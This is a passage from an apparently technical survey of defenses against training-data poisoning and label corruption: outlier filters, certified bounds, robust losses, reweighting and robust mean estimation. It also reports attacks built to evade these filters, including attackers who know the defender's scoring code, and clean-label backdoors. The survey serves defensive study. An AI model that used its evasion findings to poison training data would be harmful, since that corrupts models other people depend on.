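The extra 0.19 from the smaller shift is therefore visible in the large dataset but not in the two text collections, although the 4.75 from the larger shift should be visible in all three. At 5% corruption, an attacker could move the average by about 0.24 on Enron and 0.32 on IMDB without a visible trace. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real word counts are not independent and some vary more than others.

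### What each corruption shows to each filter

| Corruption | Distance from class centre | Neighbours' labels | Residual | Variance in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless inputs | Clear only if they lie far from real examples | Mixed | Moderate | Weak, because they share no direction |
| Random label flips | Weak if classes overlap | Clear away from the boundary | Large until the model memorises them | Weak: 0.19 at 5% in the spam example |
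| Chosen label flips | Clear if the attacker picks extreme examples | Clear if scattered, weak if clustered | Smaller, because a rotated boundary can fit them | Stronger if they share a direction |
| Targeted shift with changed labels | Clear only if the shift is very long | Weak if the shift isolates them from clean examples | Small once the model has learned the shift | Clear if the shift is large and examples outnumber features |
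| Clean-label shift | Small in the pixels | Clear if their internal features lie near another class | Small | Sometimes clear in internal features |

Since networks memorise random wrong labels only later in training, a loss filter finds them more easily with a model from an early stage.

### A worst-case bound on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks leaves open what a better attack might do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, made the first attempt at a worst-case bound for a defender who removes outliers and then trains as usual. Let $F$ be the set of all examples that would pass the filter, and $r$ the number of corrupted examples per clean one. The argument behind the earlier bound, which used the room for corrupted examples, also works with any other parameter vector in place of the clean model. This gives

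$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{\text{poisoned}}) \le \min_\theta\Big[L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + r\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

Searching for the vector with the lowest value makes the bound tighter. The bound is still approximate because it assumes that training error is close to test error and that the clean outliers the filter removes hardly affect the model.

For a filter that combines distance from the class centre with a slab, the bounds on two image datasets limited the error to 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% for dogs and fish, even with 30 corrupted examples per 100 clean ones (23% of the training set). On the IMDB film reviews, 3 corrupted examples per 100 clean ones were enough to raise the error from 12% to 23%.

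The good results also require the defender to know the true class centres. If the defender calculates them from poisoned data, the attacker can move the centres and therefore the filter. An attack on such a filter with 30 corrupted examples per 100 pushed the error on 1s and 7s to about 40%.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

The same researchers later tested five filters on linear support vector machines, each of which removed 5% of every class. One filter used distance, one used the slab, and the other three used an example's neighbours, its loss, and how poorly the main directions of variation describe it. All the existing attacks they tried failed, but those attacks were not designed to evade the filters. Attacks that were designed to evade them raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, with 3 corrupted examples per 100 clean ones, whichever filter the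 defender used. These attacks did less damage on the two image datasets with good certificates.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The most effective attack on Enron still reached 19% without the test data. The loss filter regained much of its effectiveness when the defender used a loss or training procedure the attacker didn't expect, so keeping these choices secret helps somewhat.

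TRIM and *Sever* try to filter out corrupted examples by refitting the model after each removal. But *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) finds that both fail when attackers keep corrupted examples similar to clean ones and use more of them. By the variance formula, a given shift adds less variance as the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ grows, which makes the attack harder to detect. Once enough of the data is corrupt, the fit is so wrong that clean examples can have larger residuals than corrupted ones.

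BayesClean is a filter based on a regression that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It removes examples whose responses fall outside an interval around the prediction, so the defender doesn't have to guess what fraction of the data is corrupted. According to the paper that proposed it, BayesClean holds up better against numerous, inconspicuous poisons.

### Cleaning with 22 verified examples

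Another response is to give the defender some trusted information. Han and colleagues start with a small set of examples that an expert has verified, including a few confirmed poisons. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on a separate image collection turns every picture into a feature vector. For each picture being checked, their filter, SAGE, averages the verified labels (1 for poison, 0 for clean), giving much more weight to verified pictures that are similar to it. SAGE removes the picture if the average is at least 0.5. Because the set has ten clean pictures for every poison, this happens only when the poisons have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean pictures.

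Han and colleagues tested SAGE against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 500 of the 50,000 pictures poisoned. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned pictures on average and removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, so a third to a half of the removed pictures were clean. Attacks succeeded in at most one of 20 trials per setting, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. One competing method did equally well in one gradient-matching test but removed about 20,000 pictures.

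For models trained from scratch, accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. Removing 2% of the pictures probably doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy was also about 90% after a neighbour filter removed only about 200 pictures. The training procedures may have differed in some other way.

SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, reducing their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. On Tiny ImageNet it found only half of the poisons, yet the success rate of bullseye polytope fell from 30% to 10%. The verified clean pictures also need to cover all classes evenly. When Han and colleagues chose them without regard to class, SAGE removed roughly ten times as many clean pictures.

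Finding the first two poisons may be the hard part, since professional annotators miss most poisons of this kind. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if a poison gets into the verified clean set, or if an attacker makes the poisons less alike.

### Auditing labels when only the labels are wrong

Filters for neural networks usually use the internal features of a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam show that this can work badly against the backdoor that flips 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and leaves every picture unchanged. They applied the same neighbour check to different sets of features and measured how often a flipped label got a higher suspicion score than a correct one. For an attack that makes dogs look like cats to the model, the rate was 55% with the poisoned model's features, barely better than chance. It was 97% with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained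 without labels, and 99.5% with features from the same network design trained on clean labels. The poor result therefore came from training on the flipped labels, which had moved the features of those pictures toward their new class.

Their most effective audit compares a picture's distance to the centre of its labelled class with its distance to the centres of the other classes. The table shows how many correctly labelled pictures each filter would wrongly remove in order to catch 90% of the flipped labels. Every filter except the audit uses the poisoned model.

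| Filter | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Class-centre audit on DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE (spectral filter with robust averages) | 8,555 | Never reaches 90% |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

Label-independent features don't help every filter. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups without checking labels, worked much worse on dogs and cats with DINOv2's features than with the poisoned model's. It relies on groups that form because the poisoned model has learned to respond to the trigger, which DINOv2 has not.

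After the audit and retraining, the truck backdoor's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.2%. On dogs and two other pairs of classes, about 24% of attacks still succeeded. A better detection score did not always mean a safer model. On dogs, a standard method for finding label errors scored slightly higher than the audit (0.959 against 0.951), but after the same number of examples were removed, 67% of attacks still succeeded with the standard method, compared with 26% with the audit.

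All of these tests use one dataset, one network design and one trigger. DINOv2 already recognises pictures like those in CIFAR-10 very well, so the audit might fail on medical scans or satellite images.

Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's scoring code. When the attacker chose flips to evade the class-centre audit, that audit found only 1.4% of them, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5%. Switching to the other check after an attack did not clearly improve the retrained model, and either check reduced attack success by only four or five percentage points. But avoiding either check limited which labels the attacker could flip. Even without filtering, these attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 95% for the unrestricted attack on dogs.

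## Reweighting examples and changing the loss

When a filter removes a correct example, the model can't learn from it. Developers can instead keep every example and limit how far each one moves the parameters, by changing the loss or weighting examples differently.

### Capping the residual

With squared loss, an example's gradient grows with its residual, so an extreme response can have an unlimited effect. The Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and a straight line beyond a threshold $k$:

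$$\ell_k(r) = \begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le k\\ k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & |r|>k\end{cases}$$

The gradient of the Huber loss is the residual, clipped to between $-k$ and $k$, times the features, so its length is at most $k|x|$, however extreme the response.

The earlier regression through the origin has 99 clean examples, a clean slope of 2 and one corrupted example. Suppose all the clean features are 1 or $-1$, the clean responses contain no noise, and $k = 1$.

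| Corrupted example $(x, y)$ | Slope with squared loss | Slope with Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| $(10, 0)$ | 0.995 | 1.90 |
| $(10, -1000)$ | −49.3 | 1.90 |
| $(50, 0)$ | 0.08 | 1.49 |
| $(100, 0)$ | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At the clean slope, the Huber loss cuts the gradient of the example at $(10, 0)$ from 200 to 10. Lowering its response to $-1000$ does not change the Huber fit any further, but increasing its feature does, because the cap on the gradient grows with $x$. At $x = 100$ the cap is 100, while the gradients of the 99 clean examples add up to at most 99, so the line passes almost exactly through the corrupted point.

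Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested an attack that changes only responses. They took patient records from a separate sample, moved the dose of the blood thinner warfarin in each to the opposite end of the permitted range, and added two such records per 100 clean ones, or just under 2% of the training set. The average error rose from 8.49 to 10.99 for ridge regression and from 8.49 to 11.20 for lasso, but only from 8.40 to 8.46 for Huber regression. With ridge and lasso, about 22% fewer patients had a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one, while the number did not fall with Huber regression.

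Corrupted features require another safeguard, so *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) filters the features before applying Huber regression. It proves that this method achieves near-optimal error even when an attacker corrupts both features and responses, if the clean features meet certain distributional assumptions and the defender knows an upper bound on the corrupted fraction. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) shows that when the clean features may be arbitrary, an attacker who controls the features and responses of a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples can force any method to a squared error of order $\varepsilon R^2$, however much data it has. Here $R$ is the scale of the clean predictions.

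### Correcting for known flip rates

The gradient of the logistic loss on an example is never longer than the example's feature vector, so its size is already capped, much as the Huber loss caps the effect of large residuals. Label flips can still distort the model. A defender who knows how often labels flip can use a loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the true label.

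As before, $\rho_+$ is the flip rate for spam and $\rho_-$ the rate for legitimate mail. For a given email, write $\ell(+)$ and $\ell(-)$ for the losses under the two labels. The new loss must satisfy

$$(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde\ell(+) + \rho_+\,\tilde\ell(-) = \ell(+),$$
$$\rho_-\,\tilde\ell(+) + (1-\rho_-)\,\tilde\ell(-) = \ell(-).$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$\tilde\ell(+) = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\ell(+) - \rho_+\ell(-)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-},\qquad \tilde\ell(-) = \frac{(1-\rho_+)\ell(-) - \rho_-\ell(+)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

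Natarajan and colleagues proposed this correction in 2013 as the "method of unbiased estimators", according to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). Suppose 20% of labels flip in each class and a spam email has a score of 2, which gives a logistic loss of 0.13 with the correct label. The corrected loss is $-0.54$ if the email kept its label and $2.79$ if it didn't. The average, $0.8\times(-0.54) + 0.2\times2.79$, is 0.13, the same as the loss with the correct label.

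With equal flip rates, the corrected logistic loss simplifies to

$$\tilde\ell(s) = \ell(s) - \frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,s,$$

where $s$ is the score, counted as positive if it agrees with the observed label. The correction therefore adds a multiple of the unhinged loss. This rewards high scores just enough to offset, on average, the penalty from flipped labels, which caused the failure in the three-point example.

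The corrected loss has no lower limit, and *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that it can be negative even when the original loss is positive. A network flexible enough to memorise every label can keep lowering its training loss by raising its scores, including those for wrong labels. *SIGUA* (2018) identifies this as a cause of overfitting and proposes a non-negative version of the loss.

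For more than two classes, a matrix $T$ lists the probability of each observed label given each true label, and multiplying the original losses by $T^{-1}$ gives the corrected ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proves that this correction is unbiased too. It also suggests mixing $T$ with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise.

In practice, someone has to estimate the noise rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this as the bottleneck, since it requires clean labels, several labels per example or extra assumptions. One approach in the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimates $T$ from the predictions of a network trained without any correction, but that network has itself learned from the noisy labels.

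If the defender assumes a rate $\hat\rho$ when the true one is $\rho$, the average corrected logistic loss becomes

$$\ell(s) + \frac{\rho-\hat\rho}{1-2\hat\rho}\,s,$$

with $s$ now measured against the true label. Too low an estimate leaves part of the penalty on high scores in place. Too high an estimate rewards high scores for their own sake. In the spam example with normally distributed classes and a true rate of 20%, assuming anything above about 24% leaves the loss without a minimum. The weights then grow without limit unless the program penalises them. Accuracy survives, because their direction is still right, but the filter's probabilities all approach 0 or 1.

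Flips chosen by an attacker have no single rate, and correcting for one rate doesn't undo the rotation they cause. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) writes the correction with a separate matrix $T(x)$ for each input, and a defender would have to know these matrices. In the earlier example, an attacker who chose 5% of the labels turned the average of label times features from $(1, 0)$ into $(0.90, 0.21)$. Correcting the unhinged loss for a 5% flip rate divides this by 0.9, giving $(1.00, 0.23)$. This restores the length along the clean vector but leaves the 13-degree rotation. Loss correction therefore works against random errors at known rates, even unequal ones, but not against flips that an attacker places in particular regions.

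### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no estimate of the flip rate when errors are spread evenly over the classes. Suppose there are $C$ classes and, with probability $p$, a random draw from all of them replaces the true label. The average loss on noisy data is then

$$L_{\text{noisy}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{p}{C}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\ell(z,k),$$

where $z$ is the model's list of class scores. A loss is symmetric if the sum on the right is the same for every $z$. The noise then only rescales the clean loss and adds a constant, so the best model stays the same for any $p$ below 1.

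Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, make a standard loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all possible labels:

$$\ell^{\text{sym}}(z,y) = \ell(z,y) - \frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\ell(z,k).$$

The values of $\ell^{\text{sym}}$ over the $C$ labels sum to zero. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, $\ell^{\text{sym}}$ is $-z_y + \frac1C\sum_k z_k$, a multi-class version of the unhinged loss. For squared error, it is a multiple of the mean absolute error, $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the observed label.

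The mean absolute error limits the influence of examples that the model gets badly wrong, but early in training with many classes, these include nearly all the clean examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network trained with it reached only 17% accuracy on clean labels, compared with 77% for cross-entropy. The unhinged loss has no such problem because its gradient never fades. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore combined the two in a loss called α-MAE. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-100 over three runs:

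| Labels flipped | Cross-entropy | Symmetrised cross-entropy | α-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 74.7% | 74.0% |
| 40%, evenly | 47.8% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 80%, evenly | 14.7% | 21.0% | 29.9% |
| 20%, to similar classes | 63.7% | 59.1% | 68.3% |
| 40%, to similar classes | 45.5% | 42.6% | 42.0% |

The symmetric losses help greatly with evenly spread errors but can do worse than cross-entropy when labels flip to similar classes. The training schedule also matters. When the researchers kept the learning rate constant for 95% of training and then cut it to a tenth, α-MAE reached 65.0% in the last row's setting, compared with 49.1% for cross-entropy. They had tuned each loss on evenly spread errors with an 80% error rate, so the poor results with uneven errors may be partly due to tuning.

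The guarantee for symmetric losses covers random flips at a uniform rate. It extends to non-uniform rates only under further conditions, and it does not cover flips that an attacker chooses. The 13-degree rotation above occurs in a learner that minimises the unhinged loss, which is symmetric.

### Weights from a small clean set

A defender with some verified examples can use them to decide how much weight each training example deserves. By the influence formula, a little extra weight on example $i$ changes the loss on the clean set, $L_{\text{val}}$, in proportion to

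$$-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

If the change is negative, the example helps and should get more weight. If it is positive, the example should get less.

In the earlier example with email pairs, 20% of the pairs pointed to $(0,2)$, which changed the learned vector from $(2,0)$ to $(1.6,0.4)$. At the changed vector, $H$ is the identity and the gradient of the clean loss is $(-0.4,0.4)$. A typical clean pair has the same gradient, so giving it more weight changes the clean loss at a rate of $-0.32$. For a shifted pair, with gradient $(1.6,-1.6)$, the rate is $+1.28$. The rate is also $+1.28$ for pairs with swapped labels and $+0.48$ for patternless pairs, so the method can reduce the influence of all three kinds of corruption.

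The clean set must be large enough to give a reliable gradient. With ten clean pairs and classes of variance 1, each coordinate of that gradient has a sampling error of about 0.45, which is larger than its true value of 0.4. The weights could then favour the corrupted pairs. With 100 clean pairs, the error falls to 0.14.

### Corruption aimed at a decision

Ren and colleagues derived weights from influence functions in 2018. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) adapted the idea to models whose predictions are used to make a decision. In their main test, a linear model predicts the travel costs on a grid of roads, and a second program uses them to pick the cheapest route. They measure regret, the extra true cost of the chosen route over the best one, so a prediction error that leaves the route unchanged causes no regret.

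Their method scores each training example by its effect on decisions for the clean set. An example scores well if giving it extra weight makes the model's correct route choices more secure or brings the model closer to changing its wrong ones. Each example's weight is proportional to the exponential of a small multiple of its score, and the researchers repeat the scoring and refitting five times.

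They compared two kinds of corruption, using 400 possibly corrupted examples and 100 clean ones. One added strong random noise to the costs in 20% of the 400 examples, which is 16% of all the data used in the final fit. The other shifted the costs in 40% of them (32% of all the data) by a small amount toward the point where the best route changes. The table shows average regret over 50 runs:

| Method | Random noise | Shift aimed at the decision |
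|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Huber loss | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Trimming the largest residuals | 0.854 | 0.898 |
| Influence weights | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary fit without corruption | 0.826 | 0.826 |

Trimming was the best defence against random noise, although the researchers had supplied it with the true corruption rate. Against the targeted feature shift, both robust methods did worse than no defence. The shift was small relative to the ordinary noise in the costs, so trimming discarded clean examples as often as corrupted ones.

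Influence weights still helped, but only modestly. The aimed shift raised regret by only 0.033, and the weights recovered about a quarter of that ($p = 0.036$). In another experiment, the attacker used the smallest shift that would change each corrupted example's best route, and no method improved on the ordinary fit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak influence of such small changes. However, the corruption had not measurably raised regret, which on the road grid was 1.241 with it and 1.242 without it.

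The size of the clean set made a large difference. With 500 training examples, 20% of them corrupted by random noise, regret changed as follows:

| Clean examples | Ordinary fit | Influence weights | Clean examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.986 | 1.060 | 1.185 |
| 20 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 1.247 |
| 100 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.956 |
| 200 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.887 |

At 30% corruption, training on the clean examples alone became the best option once there were enough of them. The method was also less dependable with a small neural network, where repeated scoring led to higher regret than an ordinary fit, probably because errors in the influence estimates built up. A simpler version without repeated scoring still helped.

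Clean-set weighting can handle corruption that looks ordinary but harms performance on the verified examples. It can miss a backdoor if none of the verified examples contain the trigger, because the weight the model gives the trigger then does not affect the loss on those examples.

### Weights without clean data

In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) weight training examples using only the corrupted dataset. Their attacker can change fewer than half of the labels, knows the training data and may have a similar model trained on clean labels, but doesn't know the particular networks that the defender will use for scoring.

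The defender briefly trains three small networks and ranks the examples by loss under each, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. An example's score is the variance of its three ranks. A mislabelled picture tends to be hard for every network, with ranks such as 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and a variance of almost zero. A correctly labelled picture near a class boundary might have ranks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.08.

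The main training program then samples high-variance examples more often. It divides each example's gradient by how often it samples that example relative to uniform sampling, so the expected update is the same as in ordinary training. An example with zero variance is sampled one eleventh as often as usual, so its gradient is multiplied by eleven.

Horváth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with random flips and with flips of the examples that had the largest gradients under a separate model. The third column shows ordinary training stopped at its best point, which they chose using the test set, so it flatters early stopping:

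| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Stopped at its best point | Rank-variance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| 10%, random | 87.8% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| 25%, random | 77.7% | 84.8% | 87.0% |
| 10%, largest gradients | 86.6% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| 25%, largest gradients | 74.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |

In the last setting, the model repeated 94% of the wrong labels after ordinary training and 15% after rank-variance sampling. Sampling in proportion to gradient length, a standard way to speed up training, chose mislabelled examples 83% of the time, and the resulting model had chance accuracy.

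The method's benefit is surprising, since its expected update is the same as in ordinary training. Horváth and colleagues hypothesise that a network memorises a wrong label only after seeing it many times, so a few large updates do less lasting harm than many small ones. The large updates can destabilise training. In two additional settings, one of three runs collapsed until the researchers lowered the initial learning rate.

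Rank-variance sampling handles wrong labels that contradict what networks learn early. In an initial attempt to evade it, the researchers flipped the labels whose difficulty varied most during training, and it still reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. They did not test an attacker who knows the scoring networks. If coordinated flips are easy to learn, they may not stay among the hardest examples, as the score requires.

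### Training against simulated flips

A defender can also flip labels during training so that the model learns to depend less on any of them. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, do this for support vector machines in a method called FLORAL. A support vector machine gives each training example a number $\lambda_i$ between 0 and a fixed maximum, which measures how strongly the example holds the boundary in place. Each round of FLORAL has three steps:

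1. List the examples with the largest $\lambda_i$, twice as many as the simulated attacker will flip.
2. Flip the labels of a random half of the list.
3. Take one training step on the altered labels, then adjust the $\lambda_i$ so that they satisfy the machine's constraints.

On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the researchers flipped the labels of points far from the boundary. With 20% of labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary support vector machine. With 25% flipped, FLORAL reached 76.8% and the support vector machine 71.7%. On clean data, FLORAL was almost as accurate as the support vector machine (96.6% compared with 96.8%).

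Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the labels that were already wrong, probably because mislabelled examples often fall on the wrong side of the boundary, where $\lambda_i$ takes its largest possible value. These examples are therefore often among the candidates for flipping, and flipping them restores their true labels.

The gain was much smaller on the IMDB film reviews, where the features came from RoBERTa, a language model. With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy, an ordinary support vector machine 85.8% and fine-tuned RoBERTa 77.2%. Most of FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from using a support vector machine rather than from simulating flips.

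FLORAL also improved accuracy against three published label-flipping attacks, but Bal and colleagues caution that its effectiveness may vary with other attacks. Its simulated attacker never changes features, so the training does not prepare a model for targeted feature shifts or clean-label poisoning.

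## Robust averages of examples and gradients

A single extreme example can move an ordinary average anywhere. A robust mean is an estimate that a corrupted minority can't move far. A defender can replace the averages of examples or gradients in training with robust means, rather than removing or reweighting examples beforehand.

### One feature at a time

For a single feature, the median works well. Suppose a corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ lies far out on one side. All the points below the median $m$ are then clean, and they make up half of the data, so

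$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(m) = \tfrac12,$$

where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of clean points below $m$. If the clean points are normally distributed and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, $\Phi(m)$ is 0.556 and the median moves by 0.14 standard deviations. Pushing the corrupted points farther out changes nothing.

The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the points at each end and averages the rest. In this example, discarding 10% at each end removes all the corrupted points, but it also removes clean points from the other end, which shifts the result by 0.21 standard deviations.

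Taking the median of each feature separately leaves a total error that grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features, each median can be off by 0.14, which adds up to a distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.14^2}$, or about 14. Diakonikolas and Kane give the general rate as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for $d$ features. In the spam example, the class averages are only 2 apart, so an attacker who corrupts 10% of the spam to shift every median rotates the learned vector by about 82 degrees.

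Corrupted emails can shift the coordinate-wise median without being extreme, because each of their coordinates only has to lie a little above it. An email that is one standard deviation above average in all 10,000 features lies 100 from the centre, the same distance as a typical clean email. If 10% of the emails are like this, the coordinate-wise median moves by 14, while the ordinary average moves by 10.

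The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples, measured across all features together. Every example pulls on it with equal strength, however far away it is. In high dimensions the pulls of the clean examples mostly cancel, while corrupted examples in one place all pull the same way. With 10% of the examples corrupted, the pulls balance at a distance $t$ from the clean mean where $0.9\,t/\sqrt{d+t^2} = 0.1$, which gives $t = 11.2$ for $d = 10{,}000$ features. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states that this error, too, can grow as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

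Median of means splits the examples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. It suits clean data with occasional extreme values, but one distant corrupted example spoils its whole group. At 10% corruption, random groups can contain at most six examples if most of them are to be clean. The table compares these methods for 10,000 normally distributed features, 10% corruption and unlimited data:

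| Method | Error, corrupted examples far out | Error, corrupted examples one standard deviation out in every feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | Unlimited | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 21 | 12.5 |
| Geometric median | 11 | 11 |
| Median of means, groups of five | 46 | 11 |

The robust methods limit the damage from distant examples, but they all do worse than the ordinary mean when the corrupted examples lie at a normal distance.

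The growth with dimension hardly matters when there are few features. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) uses the geometric median to combine scores from a panel of language models that grade answers on four or five attributes. The geometric median beat the ordinary mean whenever some of the models failed in a biased way, such as by scoring every answer zero. The mean did better when the errors were harmless, normally distributed noise.

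### Looking in every direction

For normally distributed data, the Tukey median's error from corruption is of order $\varepsilon$, whatever the number of features. A point's depth is the smallest share of the examples that lies on one side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. Computing it is NP-hard. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every method before 2016 either took time exponential in the number of features or had an error that grew with it.

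Spectral methods, such as the filter described earlier, avoid this dilemma. The corrupted emails that are one standard deviation out in every feature add a variance of 900 along the line from the clean mean to their centre. The clean variance along that line is 1, so a spectral filter finds them easily if there is enough data. For normally distributed data with a known covariance, the error from corruption is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. At 10% corruption, that is 0.15 times a constant that doesn't depend on the number of features.

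No method can do much better. At 10% corruption, an attacker can add different outliers to two normal distributions whose means are 0.28 apart and make the two mixtures identical. The defender then can't tell which distribution is clean, so no estimate can guarantee an error below 0.14, even with unlimited data. For a single feature, the median reaches this limit.

The small error depends on what the defender knows about the clean data. Suppose the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. The clean data might then have 1% of its points at a distance of 10 from zero and the rest at zero, which puts the true mean at 0.1. An attacker who replaces that 1% with zeros leaves no sign that anything is missing. Diakonikolas and Kane show that under this weaker assumption the best possible error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 0.32 when $\varepsilon$ is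 10%.

The error of median-of-means methods stays at order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ even when the clean data is normally distributed (*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, 2020).

Spectral methods also need on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is about a million emails when there are $d = 10{,}000$ features and a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of the emails is corrupted. With fewer emails, the sampling error of the clean average, $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ emails, is larger than the error from the corruption.

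### When examples are scarce

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested what happens below that number. They drew normally distributed points with 500 features, corrupted 10% of them, and measured the distance between each estimate and the true mean. One of their methods, quantum entropy scoring, is a spectral filter that uses several high-variance directions at once.

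| Method | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

The original filters stop removing points once the largest variance falls below about 1.7. With as many features as points, even clean data has a largest variance of about 4, so the filters keep discarding clean points. The error of 20.8 is close to 22.4, the typical distance of a single point from the mean, which suggests that almost no points were left to average.

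Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to

$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}+t/\sqrt n\right)^2,$$

with $t = 10$ as a safety margin. This is about 6 for 500 points. The corrected filters did about as well as averaging the clean points alone, for which theory predicts errors of 1.05 and 1.67. Both filters ran in under a second, whereas a method based on a large optimisation problem took about 20 minutes to reach an error of 1.17.

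In a separate test, the corrupted points were hidden in a tight cluster at the same distance from the mean as the clean points. The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median did considerably worse than the corrected filters. At high levels of corruption, these three also appeared to do worse than the ordinary mean, as in the calculation above.

Median of means, however, came close to the best methods. This is hard to explain if the groups were random, because each of the ten groups of 50 would contain about five corrupted points, and every group average would shift by about 2.2. The result would make sense if most of the corrupted points were in the same one or two groups.

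No robust method noticeably beat the ordinary mean on clean data, and none beat it when the attacker only deleted points. Deleting the most extreme 10% of points along one direction moves the average by about 0.2 standard deviations and reduces the variance, which leaves no outliers for a filter to find.

### The Lee–Valiant mean

Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, proposed a method that only needs distances from a preliminary centre:

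1. Set aside a fraction $\gamma$ of the $n$ examples and calculate a preliminary centre $\kappa$ from them, using a coordinate-wise median of means.
2. Find the $t$ examples that lie farthest from $\kappa$.
3. For all the examples that are neither set aside nor among the farthest, add up the differences $x_i-\kappa$. Divide the sum by $n$ and add the result to $\kappa$.

Since the last step divides by $n$, every example the method leaves out counts as if it equaled $\kappa$. Suppose the ten values are 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 50. The first two give $\kappa = 2$. With $t = 1$, the method leaves out 50, and the remaining differences sum to 2. The estimate is $2 + 2/10 = 2.2$, compared with 7 for the ordinary mean.

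The preliminary centre $\kappa$ can have a lot of influence. If the defender sets aside half of the examples and drops another 10%, $\kappa$ gets 60% of the weight, so most of any error in it carries over to the result. Anderson and Phillips therefore also tried a simpler version that averages only the remaining examples, and it did slightly better.

Lee and Valiant designed the method for clean, independent examples that include rare extreme values, and their guarantee doesn't cover corruption. The guarantee also requires about 28 billion examples, even with $\gamma$ at its largest permitted value, 0.5, and a 1% chance of failure. Anderson and Phillips replaced the formula for $t$ with the expected number of corrupted examples.

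The simplified method relies on distance, so it did poorly in the test with the hidden cluster. But it nearly matched the average of the clean points when the clean data was five times as spread out. Anderson and colleagues later found that it was also the most effective of several robust means on language-model steering data.

### Combining updates from many participants

In distributed training, each participant calculates a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and sends the new model back. Hospitals or phones can train a shared model this way without handing over their data, but the server can't inspect the examples behind a gradient. It can only replace the average with a more robust rule.

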